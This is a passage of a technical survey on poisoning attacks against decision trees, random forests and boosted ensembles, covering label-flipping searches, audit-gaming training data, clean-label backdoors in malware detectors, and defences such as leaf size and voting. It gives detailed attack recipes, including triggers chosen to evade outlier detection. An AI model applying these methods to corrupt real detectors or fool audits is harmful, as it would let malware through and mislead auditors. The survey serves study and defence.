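The attacker in these experiments knows the complete training set, the learning algorithm and its settings, and can flip any positive label. A spammer with a few mailboxes can change only the labels of messages that reach those mailboxes, and doesn't know what other users have reported. They could run Timber on similar data, but this would help only if the harmful flips there resembled the ones available to them.

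The forests were also small, with at most 15 trees, compared with 100 in the transfer experiments of Demontis and colleagues. They were unusually predictable because Calzavara and colleagues turned off bootstrap sampling, the random drawing of rows for each tree, so every tree trained on the same poisoned rows. With sampling, each flipped label would be missing from some trees' training data, and an attacker who didn't know the random draws would have to find flips that work across many possible forests.

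Attacking a larger forest would mainly require more computation. If the time grows in proportion to the number of trees, the full attack on Spambase would take about 21 hours for 100 trees on the same machine. That would not deter a determined attacker, but a training set with millions of rows might, because each round takes longer with more candidate rows and a budget of 10% would require more rounds.

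Timber changes only labels and aims only to lower overall accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues (2025) leave clean-label and targeted versions for later research. Labels are easier to search because each row has only one possible flip. A poisoned feature can take many values, and different values may fall on different sides of many candidate splits.

### Influence estimates for boosted trees

For boosted trees, an attacker can estimate the effect of a flip instead of retraining to measure it. Sharchilev and colleagues compute influence estimates by holding the tree structure fixed. Brophy and colleagues compare several such methods and introduce a much faster one, BoostIn.

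The slow step in LeafInfluence, the original method, is tracing a change in one leaf through all the later trees. Computing the influence of every row takes time on the order of $T n^3$ for *T* trees and *n* rows.

BoostIn ignores these knock-on effects. It considers only the trees in which the training row *i* and the target *e* fall into the same leaf, and adds up the effect in each:

$$I(i, e) = -\sum_{t\,:\,\text{same leaf}} \ell'_t(e)\;\eta\;\frac{dw^*_t}{d\varepsilon_i}$$

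Here $\ell'_t(e)$ is the derivative of the target's loss with respect to its score after *t* trees, $\eta$ is the step size, and the last factor is the rate at which the leaf value changes when row *i* gets extra weight. A positive result means the row lowers the target's loss, so the attacker wants to remove it or flip its label.

In the earlier leaf with eight spam messages and two legitimate ones, extra weight on a spam message raised the leaf's value at a rate of 0.082, and extra weight on a legitimate message lowered it at a rate of 0.204. Suppose the target is another spam message in this leaf, to which the ensemble gives a spam probability of 0.52 after the first tree, with $\eta = 0.1$. The derivative of its loss is 0.52 − 1 = −0.48. Each spam message in the leaf has an influence of 0.0039, and each legitimate one has an influence of −0.0098. Flipping a spam label replaces 0.0039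 with −0.0098, so it should raise the target's loss by about 0.014. The effect grows with every further tree in which the flipped message and the target share a leaf.

On Spambase, BoostIn took about half a second to estimate the influence of every training row on one prediction. LeafInfluence, which was supposed to replace retraining, took an hour and 45 minutes, longer than the 51 minutes it took to remove each row in turn and retrain.

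To lower overall accuracy, the attacker adds up each row's influence on many validation examples and flips the labels of the rows with the highest totals. Brophy and colleagues tested this, and note that it amounts to an availability attack. They used 22 datasets and four implementations of boosted trees, including XGBoost and LightGBM. In each case they ranked the training rows by their influence on a tenth of the test examples. They then corrupted the labels of the highest-ranked rows in steps of 5%, up to half the training set, retrained the model and measured its loss on the other test examples. With two classes, corrupting a label meant flipping it.

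BoostIn raised the loss most, but TreeSim, an even simpler method, reduced accuracy about as much. TreeSim measures how often two examples share a leaf, giving more weight to small leaves, and treats a training row as helpful to a target example if they have the same label. An attacker can therefore do fairly well by flipping the labels of rows that often share leaves with examples the ensemble gets right.

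These results are harder to interpret than Timber's. The headline figures are the methods' average ranks across all budgets, including a budget of half the training set, which is far more than most attackers control. A good rank also shows only that a method beat the alternatives, not how far a 5% budget would lower a deployed model's accuracy.

Influence estimates can also guide a targeted attack. In a separate test, Brophy and colleagues changed the labels of 0.1% to 2% of the training rows to raise the loss on a single test example, and repeated this for 100 examples. LeafRefit, which recalculates all the leaf values exactly but keeps the splits fixed, worked best. It is also among the slowest methods, and TreeSim was a reasonable substitute on larger datasets.

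A finding by Brophy and colleagues casts some doubt on exact greedy search. A ranking of training rows by full retraining soon goes out of date, because each removal changes the trees. They therefore recalculated the rankings after every removal, much as Timber starts each round with the newly poisoned data. This improved all the methods, but full retraining still plateaued while BoostIn and LeafRefit kept doing more damage. In their explanation, small changes in tree structure are mostly noise, and a method that ignores them concentrates on the rows most similar to the target.

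Timber is an exact greedy search too, so it may not be the strongest way to poison a forest. The comparison is indirect because Brophy and colleagues removed rows to change one prediction of a boosted ensemble, while Timber flips labels to lower the accuracy of a forest. A direct test would run both methods on the same forest with the same number of flips.

### Attacks on boosted trees

Without a shortcut like Timber's, a greedy attack on a small boosted-tree model is slower but still possible. Brophy and colleagues took 51 minutes to retrain about 3,700 times on Spambase with a single processor, roughly one round of such an attack. Flipping 10% of the labels would take 368 rounds, or about 13 days. That falls to about 20 hours if the work is split evenly across 16 threads, the number used in the Timber experiments.

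No published attack seems to search for poison against boosted trees by retraining them. Recent studies instead test poison made by other methods on them. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the attacker adds files made to evade malware detectors to the training data of a LightGBM classifier. These files made up as much as 10% of the data, and the damage varied greatly with the program that generated them. *CatBack* (2025) computes a backdoor trigger on a neural network because XGBoost can't supply the gradients it needs, then uses the trigger to poison XGBoost.

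In *Trust Under Siege* (2025), an attacker tricks antivirus software into mislabeling harmless Android apps, so that a detector trained on those labels will block a chosen app. Across the whole test set, boosted trees were more robust than a linear SVM and a neural network when the operator tolerated false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, but the attack affected them more than the other two when the limit was 0.1%. A single measure of accuracy can therefore miss damage at the low false-alarm rates that malware detectors often need.

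*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) starts from the expectation that boosted trees are vulnerable to false labels, because boosting concentrates on the rows it gets wrong. If so, an attack that searches for the most harmful flips should work especially well against them, but this remains to be tested.

### General-purpose search

Gradient-free optimisers can search over both features and labels and change many rows at once. They need only a way to generate candidate poison and a score for each candidate. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) describes three families for evading malware detectors: genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and zeroth-order methods.

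A genetic algorithm might start with 50 different sets of poison rows. The attacker trains a forest on the clean data plus each set and measures how much accuracy falls. They keep the most harmful sets, combine parts of them, make some random changes and repeat. With 50 sets and 100 generations, this takes 5,000 retrainings, far fewer than a greedy search needs on a medium-sized dataset. It can also find rows that do damage only in combination, because the attacker measures the effect of each whole set. However, it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sets and may never find the best ones.

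An evolution strategy samples random variations of the current candidate and moves towards those that scored best. Zeroth-order methods estimate a slope by comparing scores at nearby points, so when the target is a tree, the points must be far enough apart to change some splits.

Poisoning differs from evasion mainly in how long each score takes. An evader sends a modified file to a trained detector and gets a score almost immediately, whereas a poisoner has to retrain a model each time. Trees are easier to attack this way because they train quickly, but the attacker must do the retraining on their own data, since an outsider can't ask an email provider to retrain its filter 5,000 times.

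Some poisoning methods do not retrain the model. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (2017) mentions an earlier attack that works against any learning algorithm and creates its poison from the distribution of the training data alone. Such an attack can be used unchanged on a forest, but it does not measure how the poison affects the forest.

### Training data made to pass an audit

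Someone who controls the entire training set may not need to search at all. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* how a dishonest model owner can construct training data so that a decision tree passes an accuracy audit and then fails on new data. The attacker here is the model owner, who in ordinary poisoning is the victim of an outsider who corrupts some of the data, and the victims are the auditor and the people affected by the model.

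These audits let a company keep its model secret. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to one model without revealing it. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the auditor that this model is accurate on the audit data. The proof can also show that the company trained the model correctly. But if the company sees the audit data before it commits, it can tailor its training data to the audit data.

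Suppose an insurer saves money by denying claims, and 0 means "deny". The insurer puts every audit row *r* into the training set with its true label. For each of the *d* features, it also adds two copies of the row, one with that feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower:

$$r + \varepsilon b_i \quad \text{and} \quad r - \varepsilon b_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, d,$$

where $b_i$ changes only feature *i* and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. All the copies get the label 0. With 1,000 audit rows and 20 features, this makes 41,000 training rows.

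The simplest case has one feature and two audit rows, an approved claim at 3 and a denied claim at 7. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the insurer adds rows at 2.9, 3.1, 6.9 and 7.1, all labelled 0. A tree trained until every leaf is pure will approve only claims between 2.95 and 3.05, so it classifies both audit rows correctly but denies almost all other claims.

Luck and colleagues prove that this works with any number of features. Each leaf of a tree covers a box in feature space. A leaf that predicts 1 must contain an audit row, because all the added rows have the label 0. If the box extended as far as $\varepsilon$ from that audit row along some feature, it would also contain one of the added copies, and the leaf would not be pure. The tree can therefore predict 1 only within $\varepsilon$ of an audit row. The attack directly uses the hard thresholds that make gradient-based attacks fail.

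The researchers tested a variant on six datasets, including census, credit and criminal justice data. They gave the added copies the opposite of the true label, flipped labels in the rest of the training set, and used 1,000 audit rows, or 500 for the smallest dataset. In one test, the tree was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source. In another, aimed at denying as many claims as possible, the denial rate approached 100% on new data but stayed close to an honest model's on the audit data.

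The attack needed a small change to work on XGBoost, whose trees have a limited depth and correct one another's errors. A single true label could be outweighed by the 2*d* false ones around it, so the attacker includes 2*d* copies of each audit row to match their number. With 500 trees of depth 10, the modified attack passed the accuracy audit on all three datasets tested. A neural network was harder to control. On employment data, it reached 89% accuracy on the audit set but still had 70% accuracy on new data.

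Statistical checks of the training data don't reliably reveal the attack. The owner can add more copies of the audit rows until the averages of the training data match those of the audit data. The extra copies don't change the tree's predictions, because the tree already predicts their labels correctly.

The remedy is to make the owner commit to the model before the auditor draws the audit data. The construction then has nothing to work with, and ordinary sampling theory applies. If the auditor draws *n* new examples, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by $\delta$ or more is at most

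$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta$ = 2 percentage points, this is less than 0.001. An auditor who wants an error of at most 5% can accept models with an error of up to 7% on the audit data, and a model with a true error above 9% will almost never pass. Luck and colleagues found that six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable, often because they allowed the audit to use a public dataset. The auditor also needs new data for each audit, since an owner who has seen the examples can build the next model around them.

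## Targeted and backdoor attacks that need no gradient from the target

To lower a forest's overall accuracy, an attacker has to outvote correct labels in many parts of the data. A targeted attack has to outvote them only around one input, and a backdoor attack only where the trigger is present. If the trigger is unusual, almost no clean rows may contain it, leaving few correct labels to outvote. In both cases the attacker can create the poisoned rows without knowing how the learner optimises.

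Suppose a tree has 100 leaves with ten training rows in each. An attacker who inserts eleven copies of the target with a false label will usually change the tree's prediction for the target. The copies have the same features as the target, so no split can separate them from it, and all eleven false labels end up in the target's leaf. Changing a tenth of the leaves this way would take 110 rows.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares an availability attack and a backdoor on the same forest of 100 trees. For the backdoor, the researchers put a small white square in the corner of 5% of the training images and labelled those images as class 0. The forest then assigned class 0 to every handwritten digit with the square and to 99.2% of the clothing pictures with it. Its accuracy on clean images went from 94.75% to 94.8% on digits and stayed at 84.55% on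 clothing. The availability attack, which gave random false labels to the same number of images, lowered accuracy by only 0.55 percentage points on digits and 0.7 on clothing. Unlike the availability attacker, the backdoor attacker can also edit the test images.

### Why a greedy splitter learns a trigger

In a spam filter, the trigger could be a rare word. The training set might contain 500 spam messages, all with a link to an unknown site, and 500 legitimate messages, none with such a link. The attacker adds ten messages that contain both such a link and the rare word, and labels them as legitimate.

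| Split | Gain at the root | Gain among messages with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Link to an unknown site | 0.930 | 0 |
| Rare word | 0.010 | 0.139 |

At the root, the rare word helps with only 10 of 1,010 messages, so the learner splits on the link. This sends the ten poisoned messages to the same side as the 500 spam messages. Every message there has a link, so the link is of no further use, but the rare word separates the poison from the spam perfectly. Both sides of that split are pure, and its gain is therefore the whole entropy of the node:

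$$G(D, \text{word}) = H(D) - 0 = 0.139$$

No split can have a higher gain than this, so the learner will choose the rare word or another split that isolates the poison equally well. The finished tree still classifies all 1,000 clean messages correctly, but it lets through any spam message that contains the word.

Ten randomly mislabelled spam messages would share no such feature. If the best available split isolates only one of them, its gain is 0.011, about a twelfth as much. A fully grown tree might still give each of them its own leaf, but few other messages would reach those leaves.

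The learner's settings can prevent the trigger split. By default, LightGBM requires at least 20 rows in a leaf, so ten poisoned messages would be too few. A depth limit may also stop the tree before it reaches the split.

A random forest can split on a trigger feature only at nodes where that feature is among the randomly drawn candidates. For images of 784 pixels, scikit-learn's default setting draws 28 candidate pixels at each node. The draw includes a single trigger pixel 3.6% of the time, and at least one pixel of a nine-pixel square 28% of the time. Over ten successive nodes, these chances rise to 30% for the single pixel and 96% for the square. A trigger that covers several features is therefore easier for a forest to learn, provided that any one of them is enough to identify the poison.

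Boosting makes the learner concentrate on the poison. Suppose there are twenty poisoned messages, and the ensemble so far gives each a spam probability of 0.9. Because their labels say "legitimate", each has a gradient of +0.9, and a leaf that contains only these messages gets the value

$$w^* = -\frac{20 \times 0.9}{20 \times 0.09 + 1} = -6.4.$$

With a step size of 0.1, this lowers the messages' score by 0.64 in one tree. If each later tree isolates the same messages, their spam probability falls below one half after seven trees in total. The false labels all push the score in the same direction. If they were scattered, most would share leaves with correctly labelled rows, which would outweigh them.

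### StingRay

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can't insert falsely labelled copies of a target. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents StingRay, a targeted attack designed for this situation. The attacker starts with examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants for the target. They copy some of the target's features into these examples and discard any that do too much damage to other predictions. They then retrain a model of their own to see whether the target's prediction has changed.

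For example, an attacker with a malicious Android app could add some of its permissions to harmless apps. The altered apps are still harmless and are labelled that way, so a detector trained on them learns to associate those permissions with harmless apps. The attacker copies only some of the permissions because an app that resembles the malicious one too closely might be labelled as malware.

Suciu and colleagues tried this on four applications with three kinds of model. The table's last column gives the model's performance after the attack as a share of its performance before.

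| Application | Model | Successful attacks | Average poisoned rows | Remaining performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Convolutional network | 70% | 16 | 97% |
| Android malware | Linear SVM | 50% | 77 | 99% |
| Software vulnerabilities | Linear SVM | 6% | 7 | 100% |
| Data breaches | Random forest | 34% | 18 | 98% |

Only the attack on the photographs used gradients, to make the poison resemble the target inside the network's layers. In the other attacks, the attacker measured distances between examples, copied features and retrained.

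The forest predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. Its 74 features include misconfigured servers and how often an organisation's addresses appear on blacklists of malicious activity. The attacker plans to break into one organisation and wants the forest to predict that it won't be breached. They can't add made-up organisations to the training data, but they can get existing ones blacklisted. If those organisations have never reported a breach, the forest learns to give less weight to blacklisting.

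The 34% in the table is the average of two cases. An attacker who had infiltrated some organisations, and could affect their record on every blacklist, was able to change many of the blacklist features and succeeded in 63% of attempts. An attacker who had apparently compromised a single list could change only a few features and succeeded in 5%.

The 63% is an upper bound for this attack because the attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model. The forest was also a weak classifier, with an F1 score of 0.60, and it trained on only about 1,100 organisations. But StingRay is an outdated measure of what forests can withstand, because the 2026 attack mentioned earlier needs only one poisoned row and nearly always succeeds.

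### Backdoors in malware detectors

Companies often train malware detectors on files from threat intelligence platforms. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who submits harmless files containing a trigger to these platforms. The files are correctly labeled benign, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with that label. The attacker later puts the same trigger into malware so that the detector will classify it as benign.

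The researchers chose the trigger using SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its features and give each a positive or negative contribution. Features with large contributions influence the model most. For some triggers, the attacker gives influential features rare values, so that little clean data contradicts the new association. For others, the attacker copies a combination of values that already occurs in harmless files.

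The researchers tested this on EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs described by 2,351 features. They poisoned 1% of the 600,000 training files. With a trigger of only eight features, a LightGBM detector recognised less than 3% of the malware that it would have caught without the trigger. Its accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. With a quarter as many poisoned files, it recognised only 31% of the triggered malware.

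A neural network trained on the same data was more resistant. With 16 trigger features and 1% poison, the network still detected 11% of the triggered malware under the most effective of the three ways of choosing the trigger, while LightGBM detected almost none under any of them. The network's detection rate fell below 1% only with 128 features. The network was probably more resistant because it adds up evidence from all its features, so a small trigger has to outweigh the rest, whereas a tree can act on one feature at a time.

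SHAP doesn't require a differentiable model. Severi and colleagues computed SHAP values for LightGBM from the structure of its trees and used gradients only for the neural network. They also computed a trigger on the network and used it to poison LightGBM, which lowered LightGBM's detection rate on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. An attacker can therefore choose an effective trigger without access to the boosted trees.

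A separate test on PDF files targeted a random forest. With a 1.5% poisoning rate and a trigger of 30 features, the forest recognised 21% of the triggered malicious files on average, although results varied widely at lower poisoning rates.

Correct labels make it harder for a tree to learn the trigger. In the spam example, suppose the attacker puts the rare word in ten legitimate messages and leaves their labels alone. If the link separates the classes perfectly, the root splits on it and sends all ten messages to the legitimate side. That node is already pure, so splitting on the rare word gives no gain, and the learner never does it.

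If 50 of the 500 legitimate messages also contain a link, they go to the same side of the split as the spam. If the attacker puts the rare word in ten of these 50 messages, a split on that word has a gain of 0.065 and creates a pure "legitimate" leaf, which spam containing the word will also reach. The attack can therefore succeed if the poisoned messages resemble spam in their other features.

A recent experiment fits this explanation. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for LightGBM, using either randomly chosen harmless files or harmless files that resemble malware. On EMBER 2024, a newer version of the dataset, a trigger made of rare values succeeded on 15.7% of malware when the poisoned files were random and 99.1% when they resembled malware.

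### Backdoors in ordinary tables

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) used triggers that require no gradients, even from a surrogate model. They ranked the features by importance, then either set one feature to a value just outside its normal range or set the three most important features to their most common values. They mainly attacked neural networks, but also tested XGBoost on four large tables. In most of the XGBoost tests, the attack succeeded on nearly all triggered inputs at low poisoning rates, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

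The first exception was a dataset of forest types, where success reached only 83% when the poison had to keep its correct labels. The second was HIGGS, a table of 11 million particle collisions, where the out-of-range trigger worked more slowly than the others and reached 96% with 1% poison. One possible reason for the HIGGS result is that XGBoost considers only a limited number of thresholds per feature on very large tables. A small amount of poison can then fall into the same interval as the largest clean values, and no available split separates them.

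*CatBack* uses a surrogate model, TabNet, which is a neural network for tables. The attacker first converts categories into numbers according to how often they occur, so that every column can be adjusted. Gradient descent then finds a single set of changes that makes TabNet predict the class the attacker wants. The attacker applies these changes to some training rows, labels those rows with that class and releases the data. The victim, who doesn't know about TabNet, trains XGBoost on the data.

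The table shows the results with 2% poison. The three neural networks are TabNet and two transformers, and the attacker could compute the trigger for each on the target model. The random trigger, a simple alternative, sets about 8% of the features to arbitrary values within their normal range.

| Dataset | XGBoost accuracy: clean data | XGBoost accuracy: poisoned data | CatBack success: XGBoost | CatBack success: neural networks | Random trigger success: XGBoost |
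|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 85.18% | 85.20% | 99.5% | 93.4–99.6% | 100.0% |
| Bank marketing | 85.27% | 84.51% | 97.3% | 88.2–100% | 99.7% |
| Forest types | 96.51% | 96.51% | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Credit card fraud | 99.95% | 99.96% | 100.0% | 95.2–100% | 100% |
| HIGGS | 76.23% | 77.35% | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |

(The accuracy on poisoned HIGGS data comes from a run in which the attacker chose the other class.)

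XGBoost was about as vulnerable as the networks, and often more so, even though the attacker had computed the trigger on a different model. By contrast, the poison in Demontis and colleagues' availability attacks mostly failed to transfer to forests. Those attacks relied on the surrogate's gradient to find changes to a row that would harm the target. A backdoor attacker uses the surrogate only to choose a pattern, because the victim model learns to associate that pattern with the label during its own training.

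Against XGBoost, the random trigger worked as well as the optimised one on every dataset, and slightly better on two, so the attack doesn't require optimising the trigger. Optimisation mattered against the neural networks. On the census data with TabNet, the random trigger succeeded on only 53% of inputs, compared with 97% for CatBack's optimised trigger.

Some of CatBack's success on XGBoost could also be ordinary evasion. The attacker optimises the trigger to fool a clean TabNet, so it may also fool a clean XGBoost model without any poison. Pleiter and colleagues saw this with one of their own triggers, which made a clean model predict the chosen class in most cases. Evasion is a less likely explanation for the random trigger, because it wasn't designed to fool a model.

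A trigger still has to be rare. When the CatBack researchers tried the common-value trigger of Pleiter and colleagues on the census data, it succeeded on only 18.6% of inputs with XGBoost. A combination of very common values probably occurs in many clean rows, most of which are correctly labeled. The split that isolates the trigger then also captures those rows, and their correct labels can outweigh the poisoned ones.

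CatBack normally assumes that the attacker has the whole training set. When the attacker had only a tenth of it, the attack on XGBoost still succeeded on 95% of inputs for the census data, 83% for bank marketing and over 99% for the three larger datasets. The researchers also uploaded poisoned tables to Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that chooses and trains a model automatically. The backdoor worked on at least 97% of inputs for each of the five datasets, and the service gave no warning.

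### What the attacker has to control

Most of these results assume that the attacker can give any feature any value that occurs in the data. In a real Windows program, many EMBER features are very hard to set to a chosen value because they are hashed summaries of the file's contents, and others depend on one another. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their software could set reliably.

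With these 17 features and 1% poison, LightGBM still detected 56% of the triggered malware under the strongest attack, compared with 3% when the attacker could use the best eight of all 2,351 features. The neural network detected only 41% under one of the attacks, so LightGBM is not always the more vulnerable of the two models.

The researchers also checked whether the altered files still worked. Of 100 harmless files, 75 could carry the trigger, and all of them remained harmless. Of 100 malicious files, only 47 could carry it and still behave maliciously in the test environment. Most failures occurred because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. This inconveniences an attacker who needs to hide a particular program, but not one who can write new malware to fit the trigger.

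Fixed features also cause difficulty in a tree, because they determine which branch a row takes. Suppose the root splits on a feature that the attacker can't change, and all the poison goes left. The learner can then place the trigger split only in the left branch, and a triggered input that goes right never reaches it. The attacker can avoid this by choosing poison whose fixed features resemble those of the inputs they want misclassified later.

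StingRay faced the same restriction. Its success rate on software vulnerabilities was only 6% because the attacker could post misleading tweets about a vulnerability but couldn't alter its entry in the public databases. Hiding features from the attacker also reduced StingRay's success. On the Android detector, its success rate fell from 50% to 12% when the attacker knew only 60% of the features. However, that detector was a linear model, and Suciu and colleagues didn't run this test on the forest.

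The values in the trigger must also be plausible enough to pass a check of the training data. Rare values make strong triggers but are easier to detect. Severi and colleagues ran an Isolation Forest, an outlier detector made of random trees, on the 32 most important features. It found all 6,000 poisoned files when the attacker had chosen each value separately. It found only 204 when the attacker had copied a natural combination of values, but that trigger was much weaker and got only 17% of the malware past LightGBM.

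Utomo and colleagues show that this trade-off now favours the defender less. They repeated the comparison on a 2018 EMBER dataset, again with 17 features and 1% poison. Their success rate counts only malware that the clean model still detects with the trigger present, so it excludes ordinary evasion.

| Trigger values | Success: random files | Success: malware-like files | Poison found: random files | Poison found: malware-like files |
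|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| High but not extreme values | 46% | 94% | 26% | 6% |
| Natural combinations | 47% | 87% | 0.1% | 0% |

Clean accuracy was between 97.6% and 97.9% in all six cases. An attacker who poisons malware-like files can therefore use natural combinations and still succeed most of the time, while the outlier detector finds nothing. However, the researchers changed only the table of features and didn't build working programs with these triggers.

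Other filters have had similar trouble. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes a defence that gradually builds a set of trusted training files, and tests it on LightGBM. The defence kept the attack's success rate fairly low except at high poisoning rates, but more poison entered the trusted set when the trigger used a natural combination. On ordinary tables, an Isolation Forest found none of CatBack's 520 poisoned rows in the census data or its 9,296 in the forest data.

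A backdoor is useful only to an attacker who can put the trigger in the input at test time. The author of a malicious program controls most of the file. A loan applicant can choose how much to ask for but can't easily change their repayment history, which comes from a credit bureau. In the credit card data that CatBack attacks, most columns are statistical mixtures of the original variables, so a fraudster would have to find a real transaction that produces the required mixture. Nobody can adjust a particle collision in HIGGS to carry a trigger. The near-perfect success rates on these datasets measure how readily XGBoost learns a trigger, but not how often an outsider could use one.

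A targeted attack avoids this problem because the attacker does not modify the target. With StingRay, for example, an attacker could make a detector block a competitor's harmless app without changing the app. But the attacker has to know the target's features before the victim trains the model, and the poison works only for that target, whereas a backdoor can work on any number of inputs.

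## How far voting protects a forest from bad labels

Several of the forests described so far withstood poison that damaged other models. A common explanation is that forests are inherently robust because their trees make different mistakes, which the vote cancels out. If this is right, a forest should withstand bad labels no matter how an attacker chose them.

### Independent mistakes and shared ones

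Suppose a forest has 101 trees, and each has a 30% chance of misclassifying a given input, independently of the others. The vote is wrong only if at least 51 trees are wrong, which happens about once in 80,000 cases. If poisoning raises each tree's chance of error on this input to 55%, the vote is wrong 84% of the time, more often than a single tree.

Real trees also make related mistakes, because their training samples overlap. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, use a standard formula for this. If each of *N* trees has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the forest is

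$$\rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\,\sigma^2.$$

With a correlation of 0.3 between trees, a forest of 100 trees has 31% of the variance of a single tree, and a forest of any size has at least 30%. The formula also leaves out bias. If poison shifts every tree's prediction in the same direction, the average shifts too, however many trees there are.

For a fixed training set, the trees differ only in their random draws. As the forest grows, the vote settles on the label that a randomly drawn tree would give most often. Adding trees reduces the variation caused by these draws, but the poison stays in the training set that all the samples come from.

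### How many trees one bad row reaches

With *n* training rows and *n* bootstrap draws per tree, a given row misses a single draw with probability $1 - 1/n$, so the probability that it enters a tree's sample is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63.$$

One poisoned row therefore appears in the samples of about 63 trees in a forest of 100. With five poisoned rows, fewer than one tree in 100 has a sample with none of them. Sampling doesn't lower the average share of poisoned rows either. If 100 of 1,000 training rows are poisoned, each tree's sample contains 100 poisoned rows on average, and about 95% of the trees get between 81 and 119.

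A single mislabelled row can decide a forest's vote on inputs very similar to it. Suppose a forest has 100 trees, each trained on *n* rows drawn with replacement from a training set of *n* rows and grown until its leaves are pure. About 63 of the trees draw the mislabelled row. If an input is similar enough to share a leaf with that row, those trees return the false label, which can win the vote by about 63 to 37. If the learner draws only *n*/2 rows for each tree, about 39 trees draw the row and the false label loses. An attacker who can insert rows can regain the majority by adding a second copy of the row.

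When several rows share a leaf, the result depends on the balance of their labels. For example, ten training rows might have the same true label and always fall into the same leaf. If an attacker flips three of the labels, the false ones outnumber the correct ones in about 7% of the trees, and the vote is still right. If the attacker flips six, the false labels outnumber the correct ones in 68% of the trees and are outnumbered in 21%, so a forest of 100 trees will almost certainly be wrong. A single tree trained on all the data would also change its prediction at the sixth flip, so in this case the vote doesn't raise the number of flips the attacker needs.

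### Leaf size, depth and feature sampling

A minimum leaf size prevents a tree from giving a single bad row its own leaf. Ghosh and colleagues calculate how large a leaf must be to withstand random flips. Let *p* be the fraction of labels flipped and *m* the difference between the shares of the two true labels in the leaf. The majority label stays correct with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of rows in the leaf is at least

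$$\frac{2}{m^2 (1-2p)^2}\, \ln \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For a leaf whose true labels all agree, and a 1% risk of failure, this bound gives 15 rows when 10% of the labels are false and 58 rows when 30% are. The researchers call the bound loose. In their test on 20,000 rows of artificial data, leaves of 50 rows seemed large enough for 30% random flips, while trees with very small leaves were not robust despite the large training set.

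With at least 50 rows per leaf, voting works well against random label flips. On Spambase, flipping 30% of the labels lowered a single tree's accuracy from 89.0% to 84.1%, while the accuracy of a 100-tree forest fell only from 91.8% to 91.7%.

A depth limit has a similar effect, because a shallower tree usually has fewer and larger leaves. Both settings can lower clean accuracy when a small group of unusual rows has to share a leaf with its neighbours. They also don't stop an attacker who can concentrate the poison in one leaf, since 26 flipped labels are enough to change the majority in a pure leaf of 50 rows.

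Feature sampling makes the trees less alike and can weaken attacks on a particular split. In the earlier ten-message example, one flipped label replaced feature A with feature B at the root. If each tree could use only one randomly drawn feature at the root, about half the trees would split on A and half on B, whatever the labels were. Ghosh and colleagues also consider a purely random forest, which chooses all its splits without using the labels. False labels can't change the structure of such a forest, but they can still change the majority label in its leaves. In any forest, feature sampling gives little protection in a region where most of the labels are false, because the trees' predictions there depend on the same false labels however the trees divide the data.

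### What random corruption costs a forest

In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) balanced the classes in four binary datasets, then flipped randomly chosen labels. The table shows an ordinary forest's accuracy on clean test data, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Training rows | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
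|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 1,628 | 91.9% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 69.5% |
| Android malware | 11,607 | 98.8% | 96.5% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| Spambase | 2,901 | 94.9% | 91.7% | 88.8% | 77.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 864 | 69.9% | 68.1% | 63.9% | 52.3% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the forests lost between 1.9 and 3.4 percentage points. With 35% flipped, they lost between 17.4 and 22.6 points, which is five to ten times as much damage for three and a half times as many flips. The damage grows quickly because each flip removes a true label and also adds a false one. Where all the true labels agree, their lead is 80 percentage points at 10% flipped but only 30 points at 35%. Chance can then easily put the false label ahead in a small leaf.

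With 30% of the Spambase labels flipped, the accuracy of the forest of Anisetti and colleagues fell to 84.1%, while that of Ghosh and colleagues' forest, which had larger leaves, stayed at 91.7%. Leaf size is the most likely reason. Anisetti and colleagues used Weka, a machine learning package that by default sets no depth limit on the trees in a forest and allows leaves with a single row. The two groups also prepared the data differently, so leaf size may not explain the whole gap. The forest with small leaves was about three points more accurate on clean data, so an operator who doesn't expect poisoning might prefer it.

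Random changes to the features did almost no damage, with an average loss of 0.4 points. Anisetti and colleagues changed 10% to 35% of the features in 10% to 35% of the rows. They set values to zero, replaced them with values typical of the other class, or moved them outside their valid range.

This was a mild test because, even at the highest setting, the researchers altered only about 12% of the values in the table and left all the labels correct. In the Android data, 92% of the values were already zero, so setting values to zero usually changed nothing. Well-chosen feature changes can be far more effective, as the clean-label backdoors in malware detectors showed.

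### Why random flips are a weak test

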